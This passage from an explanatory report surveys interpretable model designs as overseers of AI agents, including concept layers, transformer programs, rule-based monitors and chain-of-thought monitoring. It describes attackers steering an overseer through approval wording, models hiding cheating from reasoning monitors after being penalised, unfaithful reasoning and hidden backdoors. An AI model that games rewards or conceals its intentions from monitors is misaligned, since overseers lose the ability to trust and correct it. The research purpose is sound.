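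The design was tested by setting one concept unit to a high value and checking whether the model wrote text of the matching kind. For four kinds of news, it did so 85 per cent of the time with adversarial training and 52 per cent without it. For 14 classes of encyclopaedia entry, the figures were 76 and 21 per cent. The concept units recognised the class of an entry more than 99 per cent of the time in both versions, so a unit can detect a concept almost perfectly and still have little influence on what the model writes.

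In their last experiment, the closest to oversight, they built a chatbot with four concept units, one of which detects harmful requests. The chatbot classified requests with 99.96 per cent accuracy on the test set. However, each of these generators had at most 14 concepts, chosen for one dataset. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the approach for remaining tied to particular tasks.

### Labelling the training text

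In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. According to the announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), people can trace any text the model generates to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data. The link to training data is based only on similarity, so it does not show that a training passage caused the output.

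A general model needs a much longer list of concepts, with labels for all its training text. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, found no suitable list and so created an annotation system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. A program splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model tags every chunk with short phrases about its subject, purpose and style, which produces about 14 million different tags.
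2. The program sorts the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discards about 17,000 that are not coherent. A language model names the others, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the labelled chunks, then labels the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Most are topics, from broad ones like politics to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting. About 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and only 8 are relevant to alignment.

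The labels are noisy. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk of text from 1 to 5. Labels from the second stage averaged 3.5, but those that the smaller model assigned to new text averaged 2.9. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, since it means the concept is at least minimally present.

They also checked whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts and had to name what the words had in common. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and were incoherent in 17 per cent. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but the annotators often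 found no clear concept in the words.

### The concept layer and the score

Steerling-8B learns by predicting tokens that have been replaced with a blank marker. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

In an ordinary transformer, the final vector *h* at each position goes straight to the step that scores candidate tokens. Steerling-8B is also a transformer, but two small networks read *h* first. One gives each named concept an activation *kᵢ* between 0 and 1. The other gives an activation *uⱼ* to each of about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which the model develops during training without labels. Every concept also has a learned vector, *Kᵢ* or *Uⱼ*. The concept layer adds up these vectors in proportion to their activations, along with a remainder *ε*:

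*h̄* = ∑ᵢ *kᵢKᵢ* + ∑ⱼ *uⱼUⱼ* + *ε*

The model scores a candidate token *y* by multiplying *h̄* by that token's list of numbers, *W*ᵧ. The score therefore splits into the same parts:

score(*y*) = ∑ᵢ *kᵢ*(*Kᵢ*ᵀ*W*ᵧ) + ∑ⱼ *uⱼ*(*Uⱼ*ᵀ*W*ᵧ) + *ε*ᵀ*W*ᵧ

Each term in the sums is one concept's contribution. The finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones at each position, so a score has at most 160 such terms.

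Three losses shape the concept layer, in addition to the usual one for predicting tokens:

- The concept loss teaches the model to recognise named concepts. The labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the program computes the probability that it appears at least once, 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − *kₜ*), where *t* runs over the blanked tokens, and compares this with the label.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever is left of *h* after subtracting the correct named ones. The better they do this, the smaller the remainder.
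- The independence loss penalises unnamed concepts that rise and fall together with named ones, to discourage the model from storing the same information twice.

The last of these has had mixed success. The measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, was 1.91 after the main training run. It fell to 1.55 after further training on better-chosen text, then rose to 2.86 when Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions. An overseer would presumably need that instruction training.

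*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version without a remainder, in which every prediction had to come from named or unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues included a remainder because leaving it out reduced capability too much in a smaller test model. They define it as *h* minus the two concept sums, so the three parts always add up to *h*. The concept layer in the finished model therefore does not change the prediction unless someone edits it.

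Evidence that the concepts matter has to come from how large the remainder is and what happens when someone changes a concept. The exactness of the sum is not evidence, because anyone could subtract arbitrary vectors from an ordinary model's *h*, call the rest a remainder, and get a sum that is just as exact.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer built this way reads the log of an agent that has used someone else's password. The log includes a note saying that "the board" approved it, and the overseer must answer "flag" or "allow". In this invented example, three named concepts are active and everything else is in the remainder. Each concept's contribution to an answer is its activation multiplied by how strongly its vector favours that word.

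| Part of the score | Activation | Contribution to "flag" | Contribution to "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × −1.0 = −0.9 |
| Management approval | 0.8 | 0.8 × −2.5 = −2.0 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 |
| Software maintenance | 0.5 | 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 |
| Remainder | – | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | – | 1.7 | 2.3 |

"Allow" has the higher score. If these are the only two possible answers, its probability is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻⁰·⁶), or about 65 per cent. The table shows that the overseer detected the theft but gave the supposed approval enough weight to answer "Allow" anyway.

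If the activation of "management approval" is set to zero, a reader can predict without running the model again that the score for "flag" will rise by 2.0, to 3.7, and the score for "allow" will fall by 2.4, to −0.1. The probability of "flag" then becomes about 98 per cent.

The prediction is exact only if the other activations and the remainder stay fixed. If the program recomputed the remainder after the edit, the remainder would include the missing 2.4, and "allow" would score 2.3 again. Deleting the note from the log is a different experiment, because the transformer would produce a new *h*, and all the activations could change.

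Removing a concept also raises the score of every word that the concept counted against. That is the desired effect here, but it can cause problems when a model is writing freely. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method for suppressing a concept therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept favours.

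### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change if someone alters those variables.
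3. *Validity*: the model has met such alterations in training, so its response is not a reaction to something wholly unfamiliar.
4. *Interpretation*: the human description of each variable is accurate.
5. *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first two follow from the arithmetic for edits inside the concept layer, but the third took extra training. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector to *h* in the transformer, before the concept layer. Late in the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the vector. The training had not included such changes, so the researchers added short phases that did. The average strength of the target concept in the model's writing then rose from 1.07 to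 1.25 on a scale of 0 to 2.

There is moderate evidence that the concepts' names describe them accurately. A language model rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens its vector promotes most, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5.

The concept layer supplies 88 per cent of the score on average, or 89 per cent after instruction training. This figure includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could put into words. The part of the score that comes from outside the concept layer may also be enough to decide a close verdict, such as the one in the example above, where "allow" won by only 0.6.

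Madsen and colleagues describe the result of meeting all five conditions as a guarantee about specified questions, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". Meeting them would not make the whole model transparent.

### What the reader of an overseer would see

This kind of explanation would already help an overseer. METR's investigators had to find out by other means that an analysis agent had accepted the attackers' own message board as a source of authority. A table like the one above would have shown them "management approval" as the reason for the verdict.

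It would not show them why that concept had an activation of 0.8. The activation comes from the dense transformer below the concepts, which holds about 96 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. It might have depended on who the board was, or just on the word "approved". An attacker who found wording that reliably activates the concept would be exploiting a part of the model that is as hard to interpret as any other dense transformer.

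Ismail and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a method that estimates how much each input word raised a concept's activation. It moves the word's vector in small steps from the blank marker's vector to its real value and adds up the effect of each step. The marker is a better starting point than an arbitrary vector of zeros because the model learned in training to treat it as missing information. However, the model was trained only on the two ends of this path, not the mixtures in between. The method also doesn't show how the layers combined the words.

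Another limitation is that most of Steerling-8B's labels describe what a text is about. A label for credential theft would presumably apply equally to a log of a theft and a news report of one, which an overseer has to tell apart. The overseer's developers would need many more concepts about conduct than the eight alignment labels in Atlas, and reliable examples to train them on.

The verdict is also harder to trace if the overseer writes out its reasoning first, because each token has its own score and contributions. By the time the model reaches "allow", the active concepts may reflect little more than the conclusion it has just written. A reader would then have to go back through the earlier tokens to find where the approval first affected the model's predictions.

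### Concept leakage

A concept leaks when its value carries information beyond what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of changing the value, but the reader would be wrong about what had changed.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how easily concept values can carry information beyond the concepts they name. They trained a network to predict two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using images that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two values. Since the correct concept labels were "no" for every image, it should have scored no better than chance, 50 per cent, but it scored 69 per cent. The concept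 values were probabilities, and digits that looked slightly more like a 4 got a slightly higher probability of being one. The second network could use these small differences even though the first had never been trained to tell odd from even.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. A network given the true labels for those two scored 0.875 out of 1. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, so information about the third concept was reaching the answer through the units labelled for the other two. Adding an unlabelled unit did not stop the leakage, because the unit did not consistently learn the missing concept. In a separate test, making the units uncorrelated did not stop it either, since uncorrelated units can still depend on each other.

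Steerling-8B relies partly on both of these remedies, through its unnamed concepts and its independence loss, which removes only linear relationships. As a third protection, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels before it predicted tokens, always at the start of the main training run and half the time later in the run. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it can't carry extra information through small differences in value. But they phased out this replacement in the next stage and did not use it in instruction training. Mahinpei and colleagues tested directly for extra information in the activations, but none of Steerling-8B's four measures of interpretability does.

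Some researchers think a certain amount of leakage is desirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model confined to one will often be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when people correct its concepts. Critics complain that leakage hides the model's reasons, and he replies that an incomplete list prevents a full explanation whether or not anything leaks.

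This defence is reasonable for a model that identifies birds, but weaker for an overseer, whose reader needs to know the reasons for a verdict as well as whether it is right. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concern about leakage helping models learn misleading shortcuts is legitimate, and does not try to rebut it because he regards it as a problem of neural networks in general. He also acknowledges evidence that leakage can make corrections fail when inputs differ from the training data, as they will when a system is trying to get past its overseer. If some information has to stay unnamed, it is safer to put it in an openly unnamed channel, where the reader can at least see how much it contributed to the verdict.

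### Could the labels be for show?

When the model Steerling-8B came out, *Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that training activations to match concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training might teach the model to produce the right signals while the real computation happens elsewhere.

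Without adversarial training, the concept units in Sun and colleagues' text generator detected their concepts well but had little influence on what it wrote. A strict bottleneck like the one Koh and colleagues built prevents this by computing the answer only from the concept values. At least some of those values must affect the answer, though they might be misleading.

Steerling-8B lies between the two. Its predictions pass through the concept layer, but the remainder can hold anything the concepts leave out, which in principle could be nearly everything. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues randomly switched off part of the remainder during training, at a rate of 10 per cent and later 30 per cent. This seems to have worked, given the 88 per cent share and Guide Labs' report that removing the remainder altogether had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks.

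These results make it implausible that the concept layer as a whole has no real effect on the model's predictions. They are much weaker evidence about any single named concept, because both include the unnamed ones. The steering results are better evidence about single concepts, but adding a vector to the transformer also affects the layers above it, so they measure more than the concept's own contribution. Before relying on "management approval" as an explanation, someone would have to set that concept to zero on real logs and check that the verdicts changed as predicted.

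The forbidden technique is most clearly a concern when developers punish a model for what a detector finds, because the model can learn to avoid the detector. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a text is about, which gives it no obvious incentive to hide anything. That could change, because Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training might reward models based on which concepts they use to decide. An overseer rewarded for ignoring "management approval" could learn to represent the same consideration with its 100,000 unnamed concepts. The independence loss would not prevent this, since a named concept that stays at zero does not correlate with anything. The explanations would then look better, but the overseer would still excuse thefts that "the board" had approved.

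## Which other designs have been tried?

Weight-sparse transformers restrict a model's connections, and concept layers label the last step before its output. Researchers have also changed how individual neurons respond, split predictions into separate parts, trained models that can be converted into computer programs, and studied models too shallow to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Most of these designs make one part of the model readable but leave the part that is hard to interpret elsewhere.

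### Changing how neurons respond

In 2022, Anthropic tried to reduce the number of neurons that respond to unrelated things by changing a single formula. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual non-linear function in each MLP with

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / ∑ⱼ exp(*xⱼ*)

The fraction makes strong neurons suppress weak ones, so an input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, but a signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore tend to give each important feature its own neuron.

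To test this, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most, and passed it if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest responses. In models with the new design and up to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of the neurons passed, compared with about 35 per cent in ordinary models. At the largest size, 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent.

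The new function alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's output to a standard size. But the function weakens patterns spread over many neurons, and the rescaling makes them strong again for the next layer to use. After the LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed to have one clear meaning also responded weakly to many unrelated texts. The researchers suspected that the change had made some features easier to read but pushed others into small activations, where they were harder to find than before. They later became more pessimistic about their test too, because a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to what it does when it is only slightly active.

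One way to stop small activations from carrying information is to allow only "on" and "off". In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks, which are lists of vectors called codes, to trained models. At each codebook, the model replaces its activation vector with the sum of the *k* codes most similar to it. They then trained the models further to work under this restriction.

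The researchers tested the idea on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best single neurons. When the researchers swapped in the codes for another state, the model predicted as if the machine were in that state. However, this model used only one code at a time, and 64 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the original model. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 96 per cent, but gave a person far more codes to interpret at each step.

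Codebooks also noticeably reduced accuracy on real text. A model with 410 million parameters correctly predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles 50.5 per cent of the time. With codebooks on its attention heads but not its MLPs, its accuracy was 46.7 per cent, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

Bilinear layers make the weights readable instead of the activations. Many current MLPs multiply two weighted sums of the input, after passing one of them through a non-linear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, leave that function out. Any chosen output of the layer then has the form *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where the matrix *Q* comes entirely from the weights, and standard algebra splits it into separate terms:

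*x*ᵀ*Qx* = ∑ᵢ *λᵢ*(*vᵢ*ᵀ*x*)²

Each *vᵢ* is a pattern the layer detects, and *λᵢ* is how much a match raises or lowers the output. The terms do not interact, so a reader can rank them by size and ignore the small ones. The reader needs no sample inputs, and so avoids labelling a unit from texts that don't show everything it does.

In a model that recognises handwritten digits, the main patterns looked like pen strokes, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear model on a puzzle in which the label depended on an image's similarity to one particular "1" or to its negative, and they recovered this rule from the weights alone. They used the patterns to construct images that fool the model.

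Bilinear language models reached the same loss as ordinary ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. In one of them, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the expected sentiment after the word "not". But unlike images, the vectors that a language model's layer takes in mean nothing to a reader, so the researchers had to interpret them with sparse autoencoders, which have all the uncertainty of post hoc methods.

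A newer design performs better than ordinary layers for the same computing power. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, makes every neuron linear and adds a gate that picks eight of them at a time from a very large pool. Once the gate has chosen neurons for a token, the layer acts on that token by multiplying by a simple matrix. Schug found that this design improved text prediction across several training budgets, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Adding back an ordinary non-linear function made the predictions worse.

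The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. The gate tended to select similar sets of neurons for similar words, such as the names of characters or animals. For some other words, including "wore", the gate's most similar selections were for words with no apparent connection. The design also moves the non-linear part of the computation into the gate, and seeing which neurons the gate selected does not explain why it selected them.

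### Building predictions from separate parts

In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford published *Backpack Language Models*. A Backpack gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of all the words so far. Because the senses never change, a reader can look up what each one contributes to a prediction in any text. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2 model with 124 million. But a transformer still computes the weights, so a reader can't see why one sense counts heavily in a given sentence, much as they can't see why a concept activates in Steerling-8B.

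Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, build separate parts into every layer. Ordinary attention can copy information from any earlier token directly. In the Prototype Transformer, that information has to pass through 32 channels in each layer, and each channel has a prototype, a vector that the model learns in training. A layer works as follows:

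1. A write gate compares each earlier token *j* with the 32 prototypes and divides the token's information among the channels. The share that goes to channel *k* is *w*ₖ(*xⱼ*), and the shares add up to 1.
2. Each channel averages what it has received, giving less weight to older tokens.
3. A read gate compares the current token *i* with the prototypes and mixes the channels' averages according to how well they match.

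The average in channel *k* is

*m*ₖ = ∑ⱼ *β*ₖⁱ⁻ʲ *w*ₖ(*xⱼ*) *Vxⱼ* / ∑ⱼ *β*ₖⁱ⁻ʲ *w*ₖ(*xⱼ*)

Here *V* is a learned matrix and the sums cover all the earlier tokens. The number *β*ₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a token's weight in the channel decays. The weight halves about every 7 tokens at 0.9 and about every 69 at 0.99. Averaging also encourages each channel to specialise, because two unrelated concepts in the same channel would blur together.

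Yordanov and colleagues trained the model on 250 million tokens of web text, which is very little by current standards, and compared it with three other designs. One was an ordinary transformer in the style of Meta's LLaMA. The other two, Mamba and DeltaNet, also replace attention with something that needs less computing power on long texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GLUE is a set of tests of English comprehension.

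| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| Prototype Transformer | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 |

A language model acting as judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing to the LLaMA-style model's. The Prototype Transformer was weaker on long texts. In smaller versions of the models, raising the maximum length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens slightly improved the others but worsened the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0. Widening the model removed most of the problem, which suggests that it had been passing too much information through too few numbers. An overseer that reads agent transcripts millions of tokens long would have to pass far more information through them.

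To test whether the prototypes stand for recognisable concepts, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most activated each one. It rated the clarity of the main theme at 6.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for the best set of sparse autoencoder features from the LLaMA-style model and 5.0 for that model's attention heads. It also found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, which means many prototypes have several meanings. The test uses only the strongest activations, which Elhage and colleagues had found to be a poor guide.

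Changing the prototypes gives better evidence. Disrupting one that responded to female terms lowered the probability of the word "women" by only 3.1 per cent on average, and by up to 16.6 per cent. Disrupting one that responded to male terms raised that probability. The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in most of these tests.

The MLPs, which researchers generally think hold most of a model's knowledge, are the same as in an ordinary transformer. In the stolen-password example, a reader might see that a channel for management approval had passed information forward, but not how the MLPs turned that information into a verdict of "allow".

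### Models that convert into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, made every part of a transformer readable by restricting it so that software can translate the trained model into Python. The residual stream becomes a list of named variables, and each component writes to its own variable. A typical attention head uses a table of which values match to find the nearest matching token, then copies one variable from it. Each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows them to one.

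The programs were more than 99 per cent accurate on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing a string of up to eight symbols. The best program reached 76 per cent on ranking symbols by how often they appear. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect program that training failed to find.

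The learned programs also differed from what a person would write. One sorting program had about 300 lines and relied on a set of partial rules. For example, one of its attention heads checked the input for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, October 2026) audited one such program, which counts how often each symbol appears. The program passed every test in its sample, but a search for counterexamples found that it answered "six" when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but "seven" was not on its list of possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

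People want an interpretable overseer to produce results like this one, which exposed a hidden failure, its cause, and a repair that they can check completely. This worked because the task was tiny. Checking every input of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10⁴⁷ runs. Automated proof did not go much further. For a related counting task, a solver needed about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours.

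The frequency-ranking program, with more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, was much harder to understand. Given the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have output 4, 3, 1, but it output 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position and found that most of the program scored the correct answer, 3, slightly above 4, by 15.89 to 15.80. One component correctly counted four 4s, but its result subtracted 8.58 from the score for "3" and only 1.45 from the score for "4", so the program output 4. The researchers could explain this error but did not work out the program's overall method. A larger version, trained on more examples with ties, made a different mistake on the same input.

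Anyone can read a line of such a program and say what it does, but understanding the program requires knowing what all the lines do together on inputs that nobody has tried. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a million ways, and a program of a million lines would contain many thousands of conditions. Software engineers can work with programs of that size because people have divided them into modules with stated purposes, and a reader can usually rely on a module's description without studying its code. A program produced by training has no such descriptions, and its parts need not have separate purposes.

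Decision trees have a similar limitation. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and developers can distil one from a network by training it to copy the network's outputs. The path to any single verdict is short enough to read, but a tree with 30 tests on each path could have a billion paths. Shallow trees are easier to understand but, like the one tested on speech sounds, they can be much less accurate than a network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones, though her evidence comes largely from data with meaningful columns, such as medical records.

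A person could also ask an opaque model to write a readable program and then use only the program. The forum post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* compares this to trusting a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. One commenter objected that intelligence may be too messy for any readable program to reproduce. The proposer replied that, if so, nobody will fully understand a neural network that does the same job either. As a compromise, another commenter suggested a chess program that would use ordinary search and readable tests of the position, with a smaller neural network to weigh the results.

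Having an opaque model write the program avoids the inefficiency of training one directly, and the model can divide the code into modules and explain them. But the proposer accepts that the model must not hide a backdoor that people would fail to detect. People checking a million lines of code from a model they do not trust cannot rely on its comments, so they lose much of the benefit of the modules.

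Much simpler, rule-based overseers for AI agents already exist. In 2025, Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published *AgentSpec*, a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names an event (such as an attempt to delete a file), a condition to check, and a response (such as stopping the agent or asking a person). The rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions in tests on agents that run code. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for simulated household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards.

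A rule of this kind could accept approval only from a company's own records, so it would ignore "the board", the attackers' message board, however convincingly a log described it. The same rule could not detect a subtle flaw in a thousand lines of new code. Readable rules therefore work well for enforcing limits that people can state exactly, but they cannot replace an overseer that has to understand what an agent is doing.

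### Making the model write down its reasoning

The last approach leaves the network opaque but limits how much it can do before it writes something. Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A model with 30 layers can therefore run at most 30 layers in a row for each token, and if a problem needs more consecutive steps, the model has to continue them in the text. Developers could make a model shallow on purpose so that it has to write out its reasoning on any hard problem.

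People could read the steps that an overseer built this way wrote, but they still wouldn't know how it produced each one. If it wrote "the board approved this, so it is allowed", a dense network would have chosen that sentence, and perhaps settled on the verdict before writing it. The depth limit also applies only to reasoning that the model needs, so a model could still reach an easy conclusion internally and then write a different justification.

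Experiments in 2025 found that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. But following a hint takes very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a model could not do a task without written reasoning, it found it much harder to keep its intentions out of the text. Together, these results suggest that written reasoning is more informative about long, difficult plans than about quick judgements, which would make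 up many of an overseer's verdicts.

Training can weaken the connection between the text and the computation. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, and penalised it when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer showed it. Rewarding a model for which concepts it uses carries the same danger. Training that aims only at correct answers puts less direct pressure on the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that such training had not made reasoning much harder to monitor at the scales they examined. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. This gives some support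 to making models weak within a single pass. AISI found in 2026 that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary models will stay easy to monitor unless developers choose designs that keep them so.

### Does a model's shape affect what a monitor can read?

If the written reasoning is unreliable, a monitor might look for warning signs in the model's activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested whether a model's design affects how well this works. Carmichael trained simple probes on the middle layers of existing models to detect when the model was about to predict a token badly. Low confidence in a model's outputs already reveals some of these errors, so he measured what the activations added. On the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error fell from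 0.51 to 0.29 when he accounted for confidence and the size of the activations. Across 14 models, the same correction removed 60 per cent of the signal on average.

The clearest comparison used Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI trained on nearly the same data with similar methods. Three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, close to what Carmichael treats as no usable signal. Six models with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Early in training, the 1-billion-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter models both scored about 0.3. By the end, the smaller model scored 0.25 and the larger one 0.11, although the larger one had become better at predicting text.

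The title, however, overstates the result. All three weak Pythia models have 24 layers and 16 heads, and none of the others has either, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, yet they scored 0.31 and 0.09, so training must matter as well as shape. The probe measures only errors in predicting the next token, which is very different from detecting deception or a bad verdict.

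Even so, developers usually choose the number of layers and heads based on performance and cost, and these results suggest that the choice can also affect what a monitor can later read. Where the signal remained, it was useful but modest. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20 per cent of answers caught about one in eight of the errors missed by a monitor based on the model's confidence.

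## How much capability does transparency cost?

Cynthia Rudin has long argued that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones, but many people who work on language models expect any constraint on training to make a model weaker. The measurements made on language models so far vary too widely to settle the disagreement. Madsen and colleagues found that their concept layer reduced capability only slightly, while Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense ones.

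### The case that simplicity is free

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate prediction generally requires complicated models. In the same paper he described the Rashomon effect, his term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that these two claims conflict, because if a problem has a great many good models, some of them are probably simple.

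The Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose loss, or average error, is within a small tolerance *θ* of the loss of the best model, *f*₀:

*R* = {*f* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f*₀) + *θ*}

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large Rashomon set, the set of models almost as accurate as the best, should include simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance *δ*, where distance measures how differently two models behave. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains 50 models that are at least 2*δ* apart from each other, and that everything within *δ* of each one is also in the set. Each of the 50 then has a simple model nearby, and no two share the same one, so the set contains at least 50 simple models.

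One worked example uses loan records from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, with 23 facts about each borrower. Seven kinds of model were between 70 and 74 per cent accurate at predicting who would default. A neural network with eight layers scored 72.2 per cent, and the highest score, 73.8 per cent, came from an interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores. A decision tree with seven leaves, which a program found in about eight seconds, also scored about 72 per cent. FICO had released the data for a competition on explaining opaque models, because the organisers thought no interpretable model could be accurate on it.

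*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect to unpredictability in the data. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and a complicated model will fit these chance differences in its training data and then do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are about equally good. Semenova and colleagues say that Rashomon sets are often large in data on criminal justice, healthcare, lending and education. These data are all tabular, with a row for each case and a column for each fact.

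Transparency can improve accuracy. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin told Scallan (2026) that she once used an opaque model to find weak points in New York's power grid, but the repairs it suggested made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the grid's engineers could see how they worked and helped her correct the models and the data. The simple models then became much more accurate than the opaque ones.

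### Does the argument carry over to language?

Rudin herself limits the argument. She classes language and vision as "non-noisy" problems, in which the input determines the answer. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. Very large neural networks dominate both fields, and her theory gives no reason to expect simple models to match them.

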